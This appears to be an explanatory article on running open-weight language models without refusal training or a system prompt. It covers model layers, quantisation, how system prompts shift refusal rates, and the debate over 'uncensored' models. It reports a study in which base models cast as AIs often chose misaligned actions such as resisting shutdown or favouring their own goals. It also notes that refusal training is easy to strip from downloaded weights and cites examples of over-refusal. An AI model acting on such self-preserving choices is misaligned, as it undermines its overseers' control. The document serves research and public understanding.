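# Running open-weight language models without safety training or a system prompt: gains, losses and risks

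## What it means to run a model without conditioning

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most people instead use language models through a website or an app. In that case, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse certain requests, puts standing instructions (a system prompt) before each conversation and monitors traffic for misuse. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid most of this. They can run the version from before the developer trained it to be an assistant, leave the system prompt blank, or choose a version without training to refuse requests.

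People disagree about whether running a model without conditioning is a good thing. Some hold that whoever runs a model on their own machine should decide how it behaves. Others want the developer to keep control, because nobody can recall a model after release. Still others would put safeguards outside the model, at the points where someone would try to use its output to do harm. The debate is often confused because people use "raw", "base", "uncensored" and "no system prompt" interchangeably. These terms describe different states of a model, and evidence about one may not apply to another.

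Conditioning here means the safety training and standing instructions that steer a model before it receives the user's text. An unconditioned model lacks refusal training, a system prompt, or both.

### Weights, and what "open" covers

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers are the weights, or parameters. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through many layers of multiplication by the weights. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

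p(next token | text so far, weights)

The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. It repeats this step a few hundred or a few thousand times to write a long answer. The expression has only two inputs, the weights and the text, so anything that changes the probabilities must do so through one of them.

Training sets a model's weights by feeding it passages of text, comparing its predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusting every weight slightly to make that token more probable. After enough passages, the developer has a file of numbers, and anyone with the file can run the model.

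*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes open-weight from closed-weight models by who can have a copy of the parameters. Anyone can have a copy of an open-weight model's parameters, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private and gives access only through an interface it controls.

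"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family, and classes Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi as open weights. He treats openness as a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much of their data but not all, somewhere in the middle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires developers of open-source AI to release the parameters and the complete code for training and running the system. It is less strict than Lambert about data, accepting a sufficient description in place of the training data itself (BigDATAwire, 2024). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases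 and found none with the description of the data that this definition requires.

Most of what the press calls open-source AI is open-weight. The difference matters less to someone who wants to run a model at home than to a researcher, because the weights alone are enough to run and change the model. The data and code matter to people who want to rebuild it or trace why it behaves as it does. Lambert notes that some licences are permissive (MIT for DeepSeek, Apache 2.0 for Qwen) while others carry revenue thresholds or acceptable-use rules, and that the courts have yet to test many of these terms.

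### From pretraining to release

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient worked example because it published every stage of a model family in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The Olmo team trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar material. They then did "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, followed by training on long documents. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Training the 32-billion-weight version this far took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors.

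Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, took about nine more days and had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good responses. In direct preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of responses to the same request, which makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A model that has been through post-training is called an instruct model.

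Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. It makes up a small share of Olmo 3's post-training data. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight reasoning model on 2,268,468 prompts, of which 89,642 (about 4%) came from safety datasets. In the preference step, the share was about 6% (11,881 of 200,000). The reinforcement-learning data covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Olmo 3 therefore learns to refuse from the same mix of examples that teaches it to write code and answer questions, and refusal training changes the same weights. Other developers may use quite different proportions, and few publish them.

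The line between base and instruct models is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and samples of step-by-step reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. The base model still trains only on predicting text, but some of that text resembles an assistant's responses.

After training, the developer decides which checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different stages) to release, so a base model can be run only if its developer has published it. The Olmo team released all of its checkpoints, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses thirteen 7-billion-weight ones, all descended from a single base model. Alibaba released only some of the Qwen3 checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of the 8-billion-weight model, but Ettinger and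 colleagues point out that the 32-billion-weight model has no public base version.

### What sits in the text

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. In an example from *Chat templates*, documentation by Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, the system prompt describes a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the model explains in pirate dialect that helicopters are not food. The system prompt is ordinary text at the top of the conversation, so deleting it removes the pirate dialect without changing the model's weights.

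A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template converts the list of messages into that sequence, adding special markers to show where the system prompt, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end. Hugging Face compares two assistants that different teams tuned from the same base model, Mistral 7B. They use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the other's. If the software omits the final marker, which opens the assistant's turn, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

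The chat template depends on both text and weights. Its markers are text, and the rules for placing them are stored in a small file that belongs to the tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. But the markers work only because the model learned to respond to them in training, and that learned response is in the weights. According to *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, Google formats every instruction-tuning example for its Gemma models with these markers and reserves tokens for them.

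The effects of refusal training are stored entirely in the model's weights, so running the model without a system prompt does not remove them. A system prompt can, however, make the model refuse more or less often.

Some chat templates insert a default system prompt when the user supplies none, so leaving the system-prompt box empty does not guarantee that the model runs without one. Researchers who report a "no system prompt" condition may have the same problem. An older Hugging Face page, *Templates for Chat Models*, shows a setting that turns this default off. The only sure way to check is to print the formatted text that reaches the model.

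### Running the model on one's own machine

Local inference means running a model on hardware the user controls. The most widely used software for it is llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how the program loads the weights, manages memory and does the arithmetic for each token. Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio build on it and add a catalogue of models or a chat window. Users typically download the weights from Hugging Face, which the llama.cpp team joined in February 2026.

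Memory is the main constraint. The weights have to fit in it, and the machine has to move them from memory to the processor for every new token. Lee and colleagues note that on many home machines, moving the weights limits speed more than the arithmetic does. Models normally come with 16 bits per weight, and *Llamas on the Web* (2026) observes that at that precision they are often too large for a consumer device to hold.

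The remedy is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes one simple 4-bit format. The software divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale *s* for each block. It then replaces each weight *w* with the whole number *q* between −8 and 7 nearest to *w/s*. When the model runs, the program uses *s × q* in place of *w*. With a scale of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.034 is stored as 3 and read back as 0.03. This makes each weight slightly inaccurate but reduces the space it takes up to about a quarter.

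The memory sum is short. A byte is 8 bits, so

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Eight billion weights take 16 GB at 16 bits each and 4 GB at 4 bits each. The table shows the same calculation for larger models.

| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion (Meta's Muse Glimmer) | 60 GB | 15 GB | Well-equipped laptop or gaming PC |
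| 320 billion | 640 GB | 160 GB | Server, or an exceptionally large workstation |
| 2.74 trillion (MiniMax-M4) | 5,480 GB | 1,370 GB | Several servers' worth of accelerators, or one very large server |

These are lower bounds, because the formats also store the scales and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Kurt's 4-bit versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model came to between 4.7 and 5.1 GB. The conversation also uses memory, and uses more as it grows.

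Quantisation reduces quality slightly at 4 bits and noticeably below that. Kurt ran the Llama model through five standard tests and got an average of 69.47 at 16 bits, 69.15 in a common 4-bit format and 65.49 in the harshest 3-bit one. School-level mathematics scores fell most, from 77.6 to 68.3 at the 3-bit setting. On a processor without graphics acceleration, the 4-bit version also generated text nearly twice as fast. However, these results come from one fairly small model, and none of the five tests measures refusals, so they don't show whether quantisation changes what a model refuses.

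Small open models can run on a laptop. Meta released one for home hardware, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* (2026). The largest and strongest open models need a server. MiniMax-M4 uses only 66 billion of its 2.74 trillion weights for each token, according to Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (December 2026). This reduces the arithmetic, but the next token may use a different 66 billion, so all the weights have to stay readily accessible. Anyone may download either kind of model, but the price of memory keeps most people from running the large ones.

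### Four cases that people confuse

These layers distinguish four ways of running an unconditioned model. The table shows which layers each one includes, assuming the user runs the model locally.

| | Training to follow instructions (weights) | Refusal training (weights) | System prompt (text) | Filters and monitoring (hosted service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Missing | Missing | Usually missing | Missing |
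| Instruct model with no system prompt | Present | Present | Missing | Missing |
| Model tuned to follow instructions without refusal training | Present | Missing from the start | User's choice | Missing |
| Instruct model with refusal training removed | Present | Missing, wholly or partly, after later alteration | User's choice | Missing |

A base model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled role as an assistant. An instruct model with an empty system prompt is the mildest case, since it keeps any refusals it learned in training. This setup is close to the developer's product, although some people call it running a model "raw".

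People usually use "uncensored" to mean the models in the last two rows, and the term "modified model" covers both. If someone removed a model's refusal training, the model may keep traces of it, unlike a model whose developer left that training out. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with access to the weights.

A developer may leave out safety training without wanting an uncensored model. The Olmo team made its RL-Zero variants by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using mathematics, code, precise instruction following or a general mix. None of these had a safety category. Ettinger and colleagues built the variants to study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning. They are intended more for research than for use as assistants, but their layers are close to those in the third row.

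The right-hand column is the same in every row because it depends on where the model runs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes a common strategy of combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring, so that a failure in one layer does less damage. The last two layers require an operator between the user and the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still filter requests and ban users on its own service, but, as AISI points out, nobody can apply such measures universally once the weights are public.

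An ordinary instruct model on a laptop also lacks a hosted service's filters, even with its refusal training intact and the developer's recommended system prompt in place. Comparisons between a hosted chatbot and an "uncensored" model at home are therefore hard to interpret, especially since the home model is usually smaller and quantised as well as modified. To learn what refusal training alone contributes, a tester has to hold everything else fixed and compare two versions of the same model, at the same precision and with the same system prompt and input.

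## How a model behaves without safety training or a system prompt

Base, instruct and modified models all write one token at a time and differ only in the probabilities they give each possible token, so it helps to start with how a model calculates those probabilities.

### From scores to text

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any positive or negative number. The program converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

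pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Taking the exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token's probability is 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or about 67%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores and the gaps between them before the exponential, and a temperature of 2 halves both.

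| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the program instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens before the draw. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens in the example cover 91% of the probability, so the program drops the third.

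If each token has a 1% chance of being an odd choice, a 300-token answer has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, and the rest of the answer continues from it. Greedy decoding avoids this but tends to get stuck repeating itself. Once a sentence has appeared twice, the text resembles repetitive text, so a third copy becomes even more probable. A repetition penalty counters this by lowering the scores of tokens already used. In a common version, a penalty of 1.15 lowers a score of 2 to 1.74, which could reduce that token's probability from 67% to 60%.

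Decoding settings matter much more for a base model than for an instruct model. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested both versions of Mistral-7B-v0.2 under different settings on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty of 1.15, the base model scored 6.61 on first turns without any examples or instructions. Its score depended heavily on the temperature, while the instruct model did about equally well at every setting. Someone who loads a base model with chatbot settings may therefore see incoherent text largely because of the temperature.

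### Why a base model answers a question with questions

A base model given the line "What is the capital of Peru?" may continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because on the web such a line often appears in a quiz or worksheet, where the next line is another question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual results: the model repeats the question, invents more questions, adds background, or gives a rambling, less helpful answer.

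A user can get a base model to answer questions, without changing its weights, by supplying text that an answer would most likely follow. Lin and colleagues put a short description of a helpful assistant and three example questions with answers before the user's question, about 1,000 tokens in all. One example asks about renewable energy, and its answer opens warmly, lists numbered points and ends with a summary. After three exchanges like this, the most likely continuation of the user's question is an answer in the same style.

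Lin and colleagues measured how much post-training changes a model by taking answers written by chat models and checking how the matching base model ranked each token. For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The differences clustered near the start of answers and in words such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". The researchers concluded that post-training mostly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

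That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. The base model was continuing the chat model's text at every position, so the opening words had already determined what kind of answer would follow. A refusal can also depend on a single early token, since changing "can" to "cannot" reverses the answer even if only one token in a hundred differs.

On the researchers' own test of 1,000 instructions, which OpenAI models scored from 1 to 5, the base version of Mistral 7B with the prompt averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the instruct version. The larger Llama 2 base model with the prompt also scored slightly higher than its chat version, while the smaller one scored slightly lower. Zhao and colleagues then tried the same prompt on newer models with MT-Bench, and the instruct version averaged higher than the prompted base version in all nine pairs.

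| Model | First turn: prompted base | First turn: instruct | Second turn: prompted base | Second turn: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the prompted 70-billion-weight base model barely improved on first turns, while the instruct version gained more than 1.5 points. The 2023 result was therefore partly due to weak post-training at the time. The second-turn gap exists at least partly because each of the three examples contains only one exchange. Rewriting them with two exchanges raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

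Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the prompt separately. The written rules about being helpful and honest made almost no difference to Mistral-7B-v0.2, and the examples accounted for most of the effect. When they kept six good answers but paired each with the wrong question, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13. A base model has had little or no training in following instructions, so a system prompt affects it mainly as text to continue.

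### One model, many characters

The text given to a base model can make it act as an assistant or as something else. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, builds a general account on this idea. It calls the trained model a "simulator" and the characters in its text "simulacra", and compares the model to a law of physics and the characters to things that move according to that law. In this account, a character can have goals and beliefs, but it lasts only as long as the text supports it. Two characters with opposite aims can appear in the same scene, and a change of scene can remove both.

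On this account, it is a mistake to ask what a base model wants. According to what janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, a model trained to predict can produce characters that pursue any objective, with any degree of skill up to the model's own limit. Training rewards accurate prediction equally whether the next line belongs to a villain or a saint.

The model computes probabilities for tokens. The argument for calling it a "simulator" doesn't require it to contain a working replica of the writer, and good predictions don't prove that it does. The training text makes some characters far more probable than others, and this matters a great deal when the character is an AI.

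*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) puts a similar idea into probabilities. Write c for the conversation so far, u for the next utterance, and z for the speaker's hidden state, such as emotions, beliefs and goals. Then

p(u | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) × p(u | c, z)

The model's prediction is an average over all the speakers who could have produced the conversation, weighted by how well each speaker fits it. "A 40-year-old nurse from Leeds" describes many people, so two runs from the same prompt may produce nurses with different politics. Adding traits to the prompt narrows the range, but only a long life story comes close to specifying a single person.

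Evidence also comes from models' internal activations (the numbers each layer computes). Researchers can often find a direction in these activations that corresponds to a character trait, and strengthen or weaken the trait by shifting the activations along it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such directions after only 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, and they could still be used to adjust the traits in the finished instruct model. Post-training had changed how strongly the traits showed but had not erased them, and most of the suppression happened during preference training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and post-training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant.

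### An instruct model with an empty system prompt

An instruct model run without a system prompt keeps the Assistant character and its refusals because both are in the weights. It loses only what the system prompt would have added, such as a name, a task, a tone or an extra rule.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much system prompts change the activations of 17 instruct models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They ran 100 questions with no system prompt and then with each of 20 system prompts, and compared the activations at every layer using a similarity score from 0 to 1. They counted a layer as altered if its score fell below 0.95.

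| Type of system prompt | Average share of layers altered |
|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal | 4.9% |

The difference between safety prompts and minimal ones was not statistically significant. A prompt telling the model it had no restrictions produced almost the same pattern across layers as prompts that imposed restrictions. Models with more altered layers also tended to change their written answers more (a rank correlation of 0.76). Usama and Chang interpret these results as a sign that models register safety prompts without acting on them deeply. But the 100 questions were about general facts, reasoning and writing, where safety instructions have little relevance. The result shows that a safety prompt has little effect on ordinary answers, but it is weaker evidence about answers to dangerous requests.

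Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did use dangerous requests. They tested 13 instruct models with 72 system prompts, giving the ten open-weight ones 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests. The analysis comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well a witness can tell two things apart from how readily the witness says yes. Let H be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and FA the share of safe ones it refuses. Then

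d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means it refuses more of everything.

System prompts mostly changed c, which reflects how readily a model refuses. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing, and was lower under the latter for all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, this drop in c raises refusals from about 74% to 82% of unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% of safe ones. Because d′ varied far more between models than between prompts, a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones seems to depend mainly on its weights, while the system prompt seems mainly to set how cautious it is. The automated judge that labelled the responses often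 missed partial help, though it matched a human rater on 18 of 21 refusals in a small sample.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a system prompt urging caution made two models safer against harmful requests split into innocent-looking pieces, but also made them refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused 4.7% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests with no added system prompt and 11.7% with the cautious one. For the closed GPT-5.2, the figures were 2.3% and 13.3%.

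The system prompt can affect safety much more when the model works as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) compared a plain system prompt with the same prompt plus an instruction to put user safety first. At the start of a session, the instruction raised the rate of safe behaviour from 23.6% to 60.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 5.7% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. With the same safety prompt, Llama-3.1-8B reached 87.4% after a run of ordinary tasks. These results show that earlier text, even from routine tasks, can affect how safely the same weights behave. Both conditions included a system prompt, so the comparison doesn't measure how the models behave without one.

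A model can also drift from its default character without anyone intending it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) traced that character to one direction in the activations and called the model's position along it "somewhat fragile". Some prompts are designed to push the model away from the Assistant end of that direction, but certain kinds of ordinary conversation also cause a gradual drift. With an empty system prompt, the model starts as the Assistant but may not stay that way through a long conversation.

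### Base models that already act like assistants

Many recent base models have also learned some of the Assistant's behavior. Olmo 3's developers put instruction data into midtraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds this practice in a growing number of mainstream models, and *OctoThinker* (2025) also calls it increasingly common. *OctoThinker* tested a mix of 89% web text, 10% worked reasoning and 1% instruction data. Even 1% instruction data improved results once reinforcement learning had run for about 200 steps.

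Developers who scrape the web for training data can also collect assistant text by accident, because the web now holds a great deal of chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training on other models' output cannot be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such output.

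The degree of resemblance varies from model to model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when it received chat-template markers, so it had not learned the format. Given plain text instead, it used the word "experience" in 15% of its answers to introspective questions and "philosophy" in fewer than 9%, compared with 35% and 34% for the instruct version. This comparison changes the prompt format as well as the weights, so it gives only a rough idea of what post-training added.

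The blurring makes it harder to know what pretraining alone produces. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* (2026) says that most base releases have some instruction data "baked in". The American company published Trinity-Large-TrueBase, a copy of the weights after 10 trillion of the run's 17 trillion training tokens. Arcee saved it before adding any instruction data and before annealing, the stage at which developers gradually make each weight adjustment smaller so that the model settles. In the model card, Arcee recommends it for research and further training.

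TrueBase is a cleaner baseline, though not a pure sample of human writing. Arcee AI commissioned more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for its 17-trillion-token dataset, much of it rephrased from existing material. If all of it went into training, TrueBase's 10 trillion tokens included at least 1 trillion synthetic ones, because the later stages used only 7 trillion tokens in total. Comparing TrueBase with Arcee's finished base model doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction data, because the finished model also had 7 trillion more tokens of training and went through annealing. TrueBase has 398 billion weights, which take up about 199 GB even at 4 bits each, so most people who run a "raw" model at home use a smaller one that was probably trained on some assistant data.

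### Hazards without a malicious user

A base model that continues text plausibly will do the same with false or abusive text. Lin and colleagues provide some of the few scores that separate the base model's behavior from the effect of its prompt. OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, rating factuality on 800 ordinary instructions and safety on 200 hostile or malicious ones.

| Version of Llama-2-7b | Factuality | Safety |
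|---|---|---|
| Base, question in a plain template | 3.14 | 1.57 |
| Base with three examples | 4.16 | 4.29 |
| Base with eight examples | 4.09 | 4.97 |
| Chat version | 4.26 | 5.00 |

Three examples closed most of the factuality gap, so the model already had the information it needed to avoid many of its false answers, but it was continuing a kind of text in which accuracy was less likely. Safety improved even more, probably because one of the examples shows an assistant refusing to suggest ways to torture a friend. Greater size did not help, as the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 1.50 in the plain template.

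The safety scores come from tests with hostile requests, so they mostly measure how readily the model complies with such requests. They don't measure how often it turns abusive after innocent text. Because the model continues whatever text it is given, that risk probably depends on the text. It is likely to continue a recipe as a recipe, but it may well continue a quarrel pasted from a forum with more insults, even if the user only wanted a summary.

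A less obvious hazard is that when the character is an AI, the model may predict that it would deceive its makers or resist being switched off, because web text contains many stories and arguments about machines that do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary web data, and another used web data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

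The team then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned action always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Each scenario appeared in eight formats, with the actions in both orders. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources, but not the 1,503 drawn from textbooks.

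| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% suggests that it had little guidance either way, more than that it had a settled preference for misbehaviour. The differences between versions are more informative. Filtering out AI discussion cut misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook ones, so what the model had read about AI affected what it predicted an AI would do. The documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to questions they did not cover. The documents about misbehaving AIs added six points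 on the article questions and none on the textbook ones, so the evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the evidence that good ones help.

Post-training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same post-training, including about 150,000 safety examples in the first stage, and then tested them with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AIs. The safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. Refusal training may therefore do little to reduce this hazard, so removing that training may not increase it much.

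The models were small, each version was trained only once, and the tests asked them to choose between options, not to carry out a plan. The practical risk is greatest when someone gives a base model tools and tells it that it is an AI agent, because its predictions about what such an agent would do then become actions.

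## The case for the user's control

Eric Hartford's May 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* gives four reasons why people should be able to run an instruct model that doesn't refuse. Hartford, who trains and publishes such models, limits his case to models that people run for themselves. He calls OpenAI's refusal training "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and he thinks a chatbot open to the whole public should resist explaining how to make bombs or methamphetamine. He also notes that refusals protect the company politically and legally.

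### Whose values a model has

In 2023, developers often built open instruct models by training a base model on answers collected from ChatGPT, so the new models learned ChatGPT's refusals along with its helpfulness. Hartford judged that those answers reflected American popular culture, American law and progressive politics. He writes that there are other countries, with factions within each, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve their own models.

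His argument doesn't depend on his view of ChatGPT's politics, which was an impression rather than a measurement. Somebody has to choose what a model refuses, and the choice will suit some people better than others. The complaint now applies to companies other than OpenAI. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models that AISI tested in July 2026 as candidates for the lead in cybersecurity, both come from Chinese companies. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) count it as an advantage of open models that engineers can train away unwanted behaviour such as censorship.

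However, wanting models with many sets of values doesn't by itself justify a model with no refusals, since most of the groups on Hartford's list would probably want a model to decline some requests. Removing refusals also doesn't make a model neutral, because pretraining and the remaining example answers still shape what it writes. One reader similarly commented under the essay that refusals are fairly easy to spot in training data but biased answers are not, and that whoever deletes the "biased" ones may just be adding a bias in another direction.

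### Work that refusals block

Hartford's second reason is that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. He mentions novels with evil characters, such as *Game of Thrones*, as well as erotic role play and curiosity. He also reproduces a refusal from the data used to train one open model. The request was for a word puzzle in which a spy hides the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success. The response given was that an AI assistant cannot help with espionage.

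Safety training can get in the way of legitimate work. A novelist writing a torturer's monologue needs it to be cruel, but a model trained to be pleasant may soften it or refuse to write it. A security analyst checking whether an intruder could exploit a flaw in a client's software has to ask the same question an intruder would. A content moderator who sorts threats and slurs may want a few hundred invented ones to test a filter, which a model that won't write abuse can't provide.

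Even people who warn about modified models accept that they have some legitimate uses. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, lists catching bad actors and cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, adds that police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Hosted services can also be too strict. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) cites many users' complaints that the safeguards on its Fable 5 model were "overly broad" as a sign of how strong those safeguards are.

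An open-weight model's refusals get in the way more on some subjects than on others. Safeguards hardly interfered in AISI's tests, which included finding and exploiting software flaws and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code). DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally, mostly on the reverse-engineering tasks. An analyst who runs one of these models may therefore have little to gain from a modified version. The tests covered only cybersecurity, so they don't show whether the novelist or the moderator would benefit from one.

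Curiosity is the hardest of Hartford's examples to assess. He argues that wanting to know how to build a bomb is completely different from building one, and that the knowledge is not illegal. The first claim is true, but a model receives only the question, which a curious person and a dangerous one can ask in the same words. The second claim isn't true everywhere. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist.

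### "It's my computer"

Hartford's third argument, the one people quote most readily, is "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares the model to his toaster, car, lighter and knife, which all do what he wants. 404 Media reprinted the passage in an article about the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funding uncensored AI. Hartford ends the essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife or a car.

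The case for the user's control is hard to rebut when the use affects only the user. If a novelist writes a vile scene on her own laptop and then deletes it, the model's developer has no obvious right to object.

The argument is weaker when other people bear the harm. Owning a car does not entitle the driver to run someone over. Hartford could reply that the law mostly deals with this by punishing the driver rather than restricting the car, and that it should treat models the same way. His closing line about responsibility suggests this position, which is coherent, but it works only if someone can trace the harm to the person who caused it and punishment is an adequate remedy. A model running on a home computer leaves no record with anyone else, and punishment is a poor remedy if many people have died.

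Some products that people own have built-in limits to protect others. Many colour photocopiers, for example, won't copy banknotes, and few owners feel wronged. Whether a language model should have such limits depends on how much harm its refusals prevent, and owning the computer doesn't change that.

The argument from ownership also covers less than it seems to. Someone who downloads a model owns the computer but usually holds the weights under a licence, which may restrict their use. And a right to alter one's own copy doesn't oblige anybody else to supply an altered one. Ownership therefore better supports modifying a model at home than publishing the result to thousands of strangers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar distinction in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He said that determined criminals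 could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the models to everyone is quite different.

### Adding one's own rules

Hartford's fourth argument is about what he calls composable alignment, rules that each user can put together from parts. He says that building it requires starting with an unaligned instruct model, because otherwise there is "nothing to build alignment on top of".

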